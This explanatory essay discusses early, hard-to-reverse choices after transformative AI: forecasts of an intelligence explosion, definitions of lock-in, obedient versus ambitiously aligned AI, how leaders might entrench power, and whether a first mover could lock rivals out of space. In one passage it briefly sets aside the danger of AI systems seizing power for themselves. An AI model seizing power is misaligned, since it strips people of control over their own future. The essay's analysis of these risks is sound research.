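# Early decisions after transformative AI that may be hard to reverse

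## What is an early decision point, and what does it mean for an AI to be obedient?

An early decision point is a choice that arises soon after transformative AI, is hard to reverse, and has effects that could last as long as civilization. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by doing most of the work that people now do. Two such choices are who may claim the stars and who governs the organization that controls the most capable AI. Governments have faced choices this large before, but usually decades apart and with time to correct their first decision. After transformative AI, a handful of companies, officials and states might make several of them within a few years.

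Much of the writing on the subject comes from philosophers and AI researchers connected with Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their argument depends on a forecast about speed.

### A century of change in a decade

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest argument that it would also speed up the rest of science and technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to compress about a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten.

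To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in under eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The speedup matters because people do not think or negotiate faster when technology advances faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second comparison, a century with the same technological change in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

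The forecast starts from the growth rates of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. The research effort that AI can supply grows, by the forecast's estimate, at least 25-fold a year, because companies add about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI effort matches human effort, it largely determines how fast the total grows.

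A compressed century, meaning a century of progress in a decade, would take far more than ten times the research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Using a simple growth model that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. They then project two cases for the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

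| Growth per year | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running AI | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort (the three combined) | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort after ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

The conservative case assumes that limits on electricity have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not accelerate its own software research. It still yields progress that would take more than three hundred years at present rates. The aggressive case adds a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms. This loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, and the estimated chance of an accelerating loop is roughly even.

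Research also takes physical work. Drug trials take years however clever the researchers are, and someone has to build the laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, so they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case still provides a thousand times that increase. They also expect abundant AI labor to design better experiments and get more out of old data. Average progress across fields could reach a century's worth even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

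That margin is less reassuring than it looks because the allowance for experiments is an assumption. If experiments are a true bottleneck, adding thinkers stops helping at some point. The reply about averages also matters for which decisions come early. A century of progress made up mostly of mathematics and software would quickly raise questions about conscious programs, but it would not make it possible to travel to another star. For that, the forecast relies on a further step that the paper calls an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that build more robots, and industrial output doubles every few years or even every few months.

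By late 2026 AI was doing much of the daily work of AI research but had not taken it over. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged that this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time the following April.

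The length of task that AI can complete is growing faster than the 2025 forecast assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of seven months and extrapolated to month-long tasks in three to six years. By mid-2026 the doubling time had fallen to roughly four months, The Next Web reports, citing figures from METR, a non-profit that benchmarks AI. At that pace, AI would reach month-long tasks in a little over half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

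### Three tests

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean all developments in such a decade whose handling would greatly affect the future, from engineered pandemics to mass persuasion. Early decision points are a narrower class of choices that must meet three criteria.

An early decision point has to meet three conditions. It comes within the first years after transformative AI, before anyone has had much chance to learn how the new world works. It is hard to reverse, so people who come to regret the decision either cannot undo it or are unlikely to do what undoing it would require. Its effects also persist for a good part of civilization's lifetime. A decision can be hard to reverse without having such lasting effects. For example, a city that demolishes its cathedral cannot get it back, but the loss may make no difference to anybody in five thousand years.

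A permanent division of star systems among the powers of the day would count as an early decision point if it were hard to reverse. It could come surprisingly early, because the energy involved is small by the standards of a civilization that has begun to build in space. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The division would be hard to reverse if star systems turn out to be defense-dominant, meaning that territory or resources are much easier to hold than to take. The owners could then keep what they had for as long as they liked. They might trade some of it or give some away, but the final pattern of ownership would still depend heavily on the first one. If a stronger fleet could overturn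 the division, it would not count as an early decision point.

A tax rate on the profits of AI companies would not normally count as an early decision point. A legislature may well set one in the first year, and may set it badly, but the next legislature can change it, and only some years of revenue or investment are lost. The same rate would count if the founders of a new state wrote it into a constitution that AI systems enforced against every later majority. A rate might also count if it were low enough to let one company become more powerful than any government able to tax it.

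### Lock-in and path-dependence

People who write about lasting choices often use the word "lock-in". *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the standard definition. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having more than a trivial probability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

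The probabilities are roughly those that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilizations like ours. By this standard, human extinction counts as lock-in. So does many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, so that nobody can ever again coordinate them all. Finnveden later said more simply, in an interview quoted in *What is lock-in?*, that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

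Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives an older definition of lock-in, in which key features of civilization become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid it because it raises the question of who would be unable to make the change. For example, a society of beings designed to dislike a reform might be able to carry it out but never do so. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition also has a weakness, because it does not distinguish a ruler's rash decree from a view that a society settled on after centuries of thought. Lock-in is not bad by definition, and they suggest that some basic human rights might be worth making permanent.

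MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. The word "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time and simply will not. Defining it as a state that persists does not help much either, since a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust without ever staying in one state. He also imagines either the United States or China coming to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The winner's system of government might change greatly over the following centuries, yet which country won could still shape everything afterwards.

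An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilization, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. Mechanisms that could make effects last that long include AI-run institutions and the end of aging. Persistent path-dependence is a matter of degree, and MacAskill draws no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence. He estimates, based on personal judgment rather than a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking power.

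### Principals and obedient AI

By then, nearly everyone who makes these choices will be using AI to advise them and carry out their decisions. A principal is the person, company or government whose instructions an AI follows. The term comes from economics, where a principal engages an agent to act on their behalf, as shareholders do with a manager. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the same framework to argue that calling an AI "aligned" is useful only if we ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. For example, an AI that serves a company faithfully may do nothing for the company's customers.

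An obedient AI reliably tries to do what its principal wants and pursues no aims of its own. This is close to how Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, defined alignment. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* quotes his definition, which is that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do.

Christiano's *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* describes two extremes of what it can mean for an AI to learn what somebody wants. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences about the very distant future. If the person died tomorrow, it could carry on without them, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization that people would have wanted. It might spend years on projects its user would never have thought of. A narrow learner picks up the user's immediate goals, such as getting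 an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It corrects only errors that the user would recognize as errors.

The ambitious version is very hard to build, because people are unsure and inconsistent about the questions it must answer, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The narrow version looks feasible, but Christiano concedes that it may not be enough, since people will eventually want to use plans far better than any they could have made. He argues that narrow goals cover more than they seem to. "Stay in control of the AI systems I use" and "find out more about what I want" are both narrow goals, and a very capable AI could pursue them with all its ingenuity. It could also correct mistakes in a person's deliberation without knowing what conclusion the person ought to reach. Much of this depends on people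 having time to deliberate before they commit themselves, and a compressed century could take that time away.

The terms "narrow alignment" and "ambitious alignment" apply this distinction to what developers aim for rather than what an AI learns. Narrow alignment aims to make AI obedient and leave all larger questions of value to its principals. Ambitious alignment aims to make the AI itself pursue good outcomes, or values that people would endorse after reflection. These terms match Christiano's only loosely, because his ambitious learner still serves the person it learns from, while an ambitiously aligned AI might refuse its principal for the sake of everyone else. A narrowly aligned AI could be superintelligent and run an entire economy, so "narrow" does not mean limited in scope here. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* does use the word for systems that behave well in one restricted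 domain.

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which the two aims lead to different actions. A general who is planning a coup tells the AI in charge of building a new army unit to make the unit loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. An AI that obeys the law but has no rule against creating AIs that don't does as he asks. An AI with broader ethical commitments foresees the coup, refuses and reports him. The paper uses "obedient" for AI that follows instructions with rare exceptions, so the line between the two aims is blurred in practice. It also describes a middle course, compromise alignment, in which a broad coalition of powerful parties agrees in advance on how AI will behave and can check that it does.

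### Six choices and one assumption

Six choices stand out as likely early decision points:

- who may take the energy and materials of the solar system;
- how people divide the star systems and galaxies beyond it;
- who may create digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and may have interests of their own, and what standing those minds have;
- who governs the first organization that controls transformative AI;
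- what settlement states reach with one another afterwards;
- which AI-enforced commitments people make, meaning laws, treaties or promises that AI systems carry out whether or not the parties still want them.

The assumption behind all six is that the AI does what its principals want. This sets aside the danger that AI systems seize power for themselves, which MacAskill and Moorhouse regard as serious and still neglected. They object only to the common belief that this danger is all that matters, and that AI will take care of the rest once alignment succeeds. Whether people served by obedient AI would choose well is a separate question.

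There is some support for the assumption as a forecast. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that developers will probably aim for obedience first, because they would not have to specify human values precisely and could correct the system, with its help, as it grows more capable. But they may not succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic described a future in which AI improves itself, limited only by computing power, and wrote that whether alignment can be solved in that future is among the things it is least certain about. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, which favors obedience as the goal, acknowledges that even a developer who achieves it cannot guarantee that every other AI is obedient or that the instructions are good.

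## Why might these choices be harder to undo than earlier ones?

A common objection to worrying about permanent mistakes is that the effects of any choice fade. People who study the long-term future call this the "wash out" objection. Empires fall, religions split, and later generations rewrite constitutions. Someone in the year 1000 who wanted to improve the world of 2000 would have had little idea what to do. Those who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, because humanity could not recover from it.

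MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought first questions the exception for human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of space. Together, these estimates imply only about a one-in-four chance that such an extinction would leave the region empty. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here, so anyone who thinks it matters greatly for the distant future must believe that some civilizations would be predictably better than others. Fear of an AI takeover rests on the same belief, because the AI systems would probably build a civilization of their own. People who hold that belief can't easily insist that the differences between human-run futures must disappear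 over time.

### Why the flux might end

MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux but says it need not stay that way, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in a slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, or ran into inventions, disasters and foreign armies. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes. It might do so by enforcing constitutions, by letting people design the preferences of new beings, or in several other ways.

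Until now, even rulers who were never overthrown have eventually died. AI-driven medicine might end aging, and a mind running on a computer would not age at all. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, since they would enjoy it for longer.

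In the short run, though, a dictator's death has rarely changed much. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor in Good Authority, examines all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power five years later in 76 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent after coups, revolts and other kinds of exit. The comparison is uneven, because people stage coups and revolts against regimes that are already in trouble. Five years is also too short to tell whether a ruler's values survive. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by almost four decades, but his successor denounced him within three years. Ending death would probably matter most where one person holds nearly all the power. Among these highly personal dictatorships, 22 percent collapsed when the leader died, compared with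 6 percent of dictatorships with a strong party or similar institutions.

People may also learn to edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind, and a party loyalist could do the same to prove his devotion. MacAskill expects people who aren't extremists to face pressure to do this too, since ordinary communities might want members to make their abhorrence of certain views unshakeable. Some edits would also remove any motive to undo them, such as choosing to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. These edits would shape civilization only if the people who made them held on to power, which may be hard against competitors who can still change their minds.

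New technology has caused much of the upheaval of the past. It would stop doing so at technological maturity, the point at which civilization has discovered essentially everything it can. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid many disasters and mistakes. But if a century of progress were compressed into a decade, governments would first have to survive more new technology than any government has ever faced in so short a time. Only those that survived would benefit from the stability that followed.

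A ruler who is secure at home can still lose to a foreign power. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest, because accelerating growth can turn a small lead into a decisive one. With no rivals left, neither war nor a more successful neighbor would force change. A world dictator might still step down or reconsider, but would never have to face an opponent's arguments. MacAskill also thinks the people likely to win such a position would be more prone than average to sadism and psychopathy.

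A division of power among many states or groups could also become permanent if defenders had enough of an advantage that none could conquer the others. Castles and trenches once favored defenders, but attackers eventually found ways past them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, no new weapon would end it. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each power could simply keep what it had.

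### From ten years in power to permanent power

Leaders could entrench themselves even if none of these technologies exist when they take power. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can count on only ten years in office. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks reaching it may already be possible.

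The chance of holding power indefinitely depends on whether the risk of losing it keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in the first period. If it halves in each later period, the chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 percent. If it stays at 10 percent, the chance of still being in power falls toward zero. The table shows both cases for MacAskill's doubling periods, along with a government that faces a 10 percent risk every ten years.

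| Periods completed | Years in power | Risk halves each period | Risk stays at 10% per period | Risk stays at 10% per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 82% | 59% | 4% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 81% | 35% | almost zero |
| 20 | about 10 million | 81% | 12% | almost zero |
| 40 | about 11 trillion | 81% | 1.5% | almost zero |

The fourth column falls slowly because the periods get longer. A steady 10 percent risk per period means the annual risk halves from one period to the next, which is already strong entrenchment.

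For the 81 percent case to hold, every danger to the government must keep shrinking. A single danger with a fixed minimum, such as a 1 percent chance per period that the leaders fall out among themselves, would eventually bring the government's chance of survival back toward zero. The leaders and their successors must also keep wanting power, and the government must get through the first period, which accounts for more than half of the total risk.

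Real autocrats do seem to become safer with time, up to a point. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Those who were at least 65 and had ruled for twenty years or more ended up ruling for a median of thirty years. Thirteen authoritarian leaders extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them stayed at least another decade, died in office, or both. But Kristin McKie, whose research they cite, found that about half of all leaders who tried to get around term limits between 1975 and 2018 failed.

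This pattern arises partly because weak rulers fall early. Those who reach twenty years were probably stronger from the start, so the average risk would fall even if no ruler's own position improved. Some dangers also persist. Among leaders who lasted twenty years, coups removed only 10 percent, but revolts still removed 24 percent. Another 31 percent died in office, which an end to aging would largely prevent.

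Values can outlast the people who establish them in the same way. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the United States Constitution may have reached escape velocity. Their liberal ideas have survived in recognizable form for more than two centuries, and could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on them.

### A third of the variance

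MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, which would leave most of it unsettled. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose someone listed every way the long-run future might go, with a probability and a value for each, and did so again in 2100. On MacAskill's estimate, the second list would on average have about two-thirds of the variance of the first. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would shrink by only about 18 percent.

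MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave AGI a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045. Getting from that forecast to "a third" requires judging whether anyone will try to make their power permanent and whether they will succeed. He expects attempts because people in power have made them so often, from the medieval crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. Someone who accepts the same AGI forecast but thinks that voters and rivals usually defeat such attempts could reasonably put the figure at a few percent.

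### The case for ordinary institutions

*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, argues that markets governed by democracies remain the best way to handle even the far future. Goldstein and Salib think that writers on the long-term future underrate voters and rivals. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialization, including falling wages and the concentration of wealth and power, and predicted crisis. But wages today are far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have designed this outcome, or imagined that a coal miner's descendant might work as an ultrasound technician. It came about through many small corrections in markets and elections.

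Markets draw out knowledge that people cannot put into words. Customers reveal what they want by choosing between products at different prices, and firms that guess wrong lose business to firms that guess right. An early lead need not last. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, yet neither dominates its world market today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, inventors find substitutes, and governments break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib expect the same forces to affect claims in space.

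Democracy corrects errors even when voters know little about policy. They need only notice that things are going badly and vote out whoever is in charge. The losing side accepts the result because it expects another chance. Goldstein and Salib think this way of correcting errors will become more valuable after transformative AI, when nobody can know in advance which policies will work and a bad ruler might otherwise stay in power for centuries. They concede that another standard argument for democracy, that it pools what many voters know, will weaken as forecasting technology improves.

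They also dispute some of the reasons for expecting these choices to be permanent. Long lives could make people more careful, since someone who expects to be alive in a thousand years has selfish reasons to want the future to go well. People who isolate themselves to protect their convictions may die without followers, while those who go out to persuade others risk changing their own minds. And technological change might never stop. In computer science, for example, people kept inventing long after they had worked out the basic theory of computation.

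Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden and colleagues' argument that lock-in is feasible assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, individual rights and the separation of powers all help to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib also see little reason for groups in a free society to give up their future chances to win. This is a good reply to the idea that everyone might agree to a permanent settlement. It is a weaker reply to MacAskill's fear that one country will pull so far ahead that it does not need anyone else's agreement.

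Goldstein and Salib think even fixed values might do limited harm, because markets can serve selfish and unethical people well. They admit that this argument treats welfare as people getting what they prefer. If a good life depends on something else, such as pleasure or friendship, a rich society with mistaken values could lack it forever. They also expect liberal societies to need new rules, perhaps radically new ones, and worry that a long reflection would block the growth that liberalism normally brings.

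### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Marx's prediction failed in societies where rulers needed ordinary people to work and to fight. Goldstein and Salib themselves draw on a theory of democracy, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which such leverage is essential. In this theory, the poor threaten to revolt and the rich offer to share their wealth, but the poor do not believe the offer because the rich could withdraw it once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because the vote is hard to take back. If the rich had no revolt to fear, they would not have this reason to offer anything.

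Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why the threat might remain. First, new technology may put powerful weapons in ordinary people's hands, giving governments more reason to fear their citizens. That is possible, but it would also give governments a strong motive for mass surveillance. Second, AI agents may have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth. Obedient AI would make no such demand, so this pressure disappears if developers succeed in building it.

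A state funded by taxes on AI might stop listening to its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil and earn their income from abroad, whereas citizens who own AI systems could refuse to pay or shut down production. They add that if one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that taxed or seized it. Both replies assume that the government obeys elections and cannot take the AI from its owners by force. In an interview with Forethought, they also discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need a coalition of human supporters.

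In 2025 MacAskill listed Hungary among the countries where leaders had succeeded in entrenching their power. On April 12, 2026, voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in office, as Ésik (2026) describes in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*. According to Lawfare, many had tolerated corruption while their living standards rose, but turned against him when the economy stalled. The European Union also weakened his patronage network by suspending funds. So far this is error correction much as Goldstein and Salib describe it, with some outside pressure.

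But Orbán also had to accept the result. Madlovics and Magyar (2026), in *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State*, argue that his emergency powers would have let him postpone or annul the election, and that he gave way because he could not rely on the security forces to suppress the protests that would have followed. (Bálint Magyar, a sociologist and former minister, is not the Péter Magyar who won the election.) In 2025 the police had been unwilling to use force against a banned Pride march in Budapest. Two captains defected before the election, even though the government had just given security personnel a bonus worth six months' pay. In Belarus in 2020, by contrast, the security forces' crackdown broke the protest movement.

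This account of Orbán's motives is an inference about orders he never gave, and it comes from writers who had long called his government a mafia state. But it does fit a wider pattern. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that when protests bring down a long-standing autocrat, security officials typically decide the outcome, by refusing to protect him or by removing him.

Obedient AI soldiers would not refuse orders to keep a defeated leader in power. If they answered personally to the head of government, a leader could lose an election as badly as Orbán did and stay in office. If they obeyed only a lawfully elected government, voters could still remove a leader, perhaps more reliably than when removal depends on what the police choose to do. Goldstein and Salib's optimism is therefore most convincing for democracies that decide who commands AI forces before those forces replace human troops. Countries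 already under one-man rule are much less likely to place them under a lawfully elected government.

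## Could whoever moves first take the resources of the solar system?

Voters can remove their own leaders but not those of a foreign country or company that grows far larger than their own country. Most of the room for such growth is in space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest goes unused.

At today's growth rates, this question would hardly matter for a long time. People use about 20 terawatts of power, roughly one nine-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if energy use doubled every year, as it might in an industrial explosion, the waste heat after six years would warm the planet almost as strongly as all human influence on the climate does now. An industry in space could keep doubling for nearly forty more years before it used the Sun's whole output.

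Whoever expanded there first could therefore outgrow everyone else without fighting them. The size of the lead would depend on whether rivals could follow. Suppose two countries each double their industry in space every year, and one starts three years earlier. The one that started earlier will be eight times larger than its rival for as long as both keep doubling. If the rival can no longer grow on Earth and cannot leave, the ratio grows from eight to about 8,000 in another ten years.

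A leader might also pull further ahead without locking others out, if larger economies grow faster. One reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an argument that an actor who began with more than half of all resources and refused to trade would end up with an ever larger share. The same discussion includes a doubt about whether space would affect the outcome, since a big enough advantage in AI on Earth might defeat even a rival who had already begun to surround the Sun with solar collectors.

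### From cheap launches to factories in space

Cheap launch is the first step and the least speculative. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, puts the present cost of reaching orbit at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. SpaceX's Starship could cut this to about $93 if each vehicle flew ten times, and about $51 with 25 flights each. By early 2026 SpaceX had caught and reflown a Starship booster, but had not yet reused the upper stage, whose heat shield has to survive reentry without expensive repairs.

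The next step is an industry in orbit that pays for itself, and data centers are the leading candidate. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Parrack and Moorhouse compare the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion in every case.

| Data center | Cost over five years |
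|---|---|
| On Earth, solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, off the grid with batteries | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The cheapest orbital case also assumes that engineers cut the mass of the equipment by more than half, so cheap launches alone would not bring costs that low.

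Cooling an orbital data center would be a modest expense, even though many people regard it as the fatal obstacle. A data center in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, but the heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and computers can run much warmer than the crewed space station. Radiators would make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, but nobody has yet flown the kind that Parrack and Moorhouse have in mind. Broken chips are a bigger problem because there would be no technician to replace them. At the roughly 9 percent annual failure rate that Meta saw in one large cluster, an orbital data center would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models, so early orbital data centers would mostly run models trained on the ground.

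Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital data centers to supply no meaningful share of computing before 2030, but think they could supply much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. Their slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and their fast one has up to 100 by the end of 2030. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt. These forecasts assume no transformative AI, which could shorten the schedule by supplying many engineers and robots.

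The steps after that are speculative. Robots would have to mine and refine material on the Moon or asteroids, then build most of their own replacements from it. So far, space agencies have brought back less than half a tonne of rock from the Moon and little more than a hundred grams from asteroids. A factory that made its own steel and solar panels but imported its chips would still depend on rockets from Earth. Until the factories could make nearly everything they needed, whoever controlled launches would control their growth. Nobody knows how long each doubling of space industry would take after that.

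### Locking rivals out

In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate what it would cost a first mover to keep others from following it into space. They look for a route to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to dominate everyone else completely without effective opposition. Everett Dolman argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that control of Earth orbit would bring dominance on the ground, but Stone and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to estimate the cost of such a lock-out.

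Soft lock-out means taking scarce places before rivals can, without using force. The best orbits for solar power follow the line between day and night, where satellites get almost constant sunlight. A first mover could fill these orbits with data centers, and SpaceX has already asked for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites. A first mover could also occupy the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that all this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs. On a project of about $1 trillion, that is an extra 5 to 7 percent, which would be unlikely to deter a government prepared to spend that much.

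In a hard lock-out, the first mover would use force, keeping interceptors in orbit to destroy rival rockets during their powered climb. The system needs a great many interceptors because they circle the planet in low orbit, and only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment. Stone and colleagues put the initial cost at $150 billion to $390 billion and the cost over twenty years at $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion. They sized the system against today's fixed launch sites, so it would presumably cost more if a rival launched from ships or built many new sites.

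The United States may acquire much of this capability for another reason, missile defense. Its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, has an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over twenty years and is to include interceptors that hit missiles soon after launch. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a 1961 Air Force program and describes the current plan as more or less the Brilliant Pebbles concept from the Reagan-era Strategic Defense Initiative. Sixty-five years of proposals have not produced a working shield, which is a reason to doubt the schedule. But the taboo on weapons in orbit is weakening. Salter's *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (2026) recounts that the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said publicly in September 2026 that the United States has such weapons.

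American launch capacity supports the same conclusion. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service. Parrack expects the country to build the means to lock others out of space but refrain from using them. One good reason for restraint is that shooting down another state's rockets would be an act of war. Another is that interceptors able to stop a cargo rocket may also threaten the nuclear missiles that state relies on for deterrence.

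Rivals could launch many rockets at once to overwhelm the interceptors, attack them with anti-satellite weapons, try to jam or hack them, or threaten war on Earth. A leader might instead consider filling Earth orbit with debris once its own industry was safely beyond it. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* concludes that blowing up large objects in orbit could raise launch costs and close some routes for a time, but would probably not stop all departures. Deliberately launching huge amounts of fine debris is somewhat more worrying.

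### Where the 85 percent and the 5 percent come from

Stone and colleagues divide the possibilities into three cases.

| Case | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Power in space reflects power on Earth | about 10% |
| Serious | Growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still recover | about 85% |
| Decisive | Hard lock-out lets the first mover dominate everyone | about 5% |

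These are overall judgments, based only partly on the cost estimates. The baseline gets little weight because industry on Earth will eventually reach a limit and industry in space will not, so an early start in space should add to any advantage a country already has. The serious case gets most of the weight because soft lock-out is so cheap that overcoming it would be more than just difficult for rivals, while hard lock-out is affordable but easy to contest.

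The decisive case requires the leader's interceptors to survive attack and stay effective while AI rapidly improves everyone's weapons. The leader must also keep its space industry supplied throughout, and that industry must grow until it outweighs the rest of the world. These conditions are unlikely to all hold, even if none looks unlikely by itself. For example, three independent conditions with a 37 percent chance each would all hold about 5 percent of the time.

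In the case with the 85 percent figure, most of the lead comes from growth and lock-out adds only a little, so the figure is not the chance that a lock-out works. "Recoverable" means that a follower could catch up, but it might lack the money or the political will to do so. If the follower did catch up, the serious case would not meet the tests for an early decision point. It might meet them if the leader used its years in front to obtain lasting legal title to what it had taken, so the state of space law matters.

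### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers. Article I allows all states to explore and use space, and requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Article II rules out national appropriation of the Moon and other celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Governments must also authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. The treaty prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors.

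The treaty does not settle who owns material that someone has dug up. Some argue that an asteroid is like the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. Others argue that taking material from a celestial body amounts to appropriating the body, and that no state can give its companies a right it does not have.

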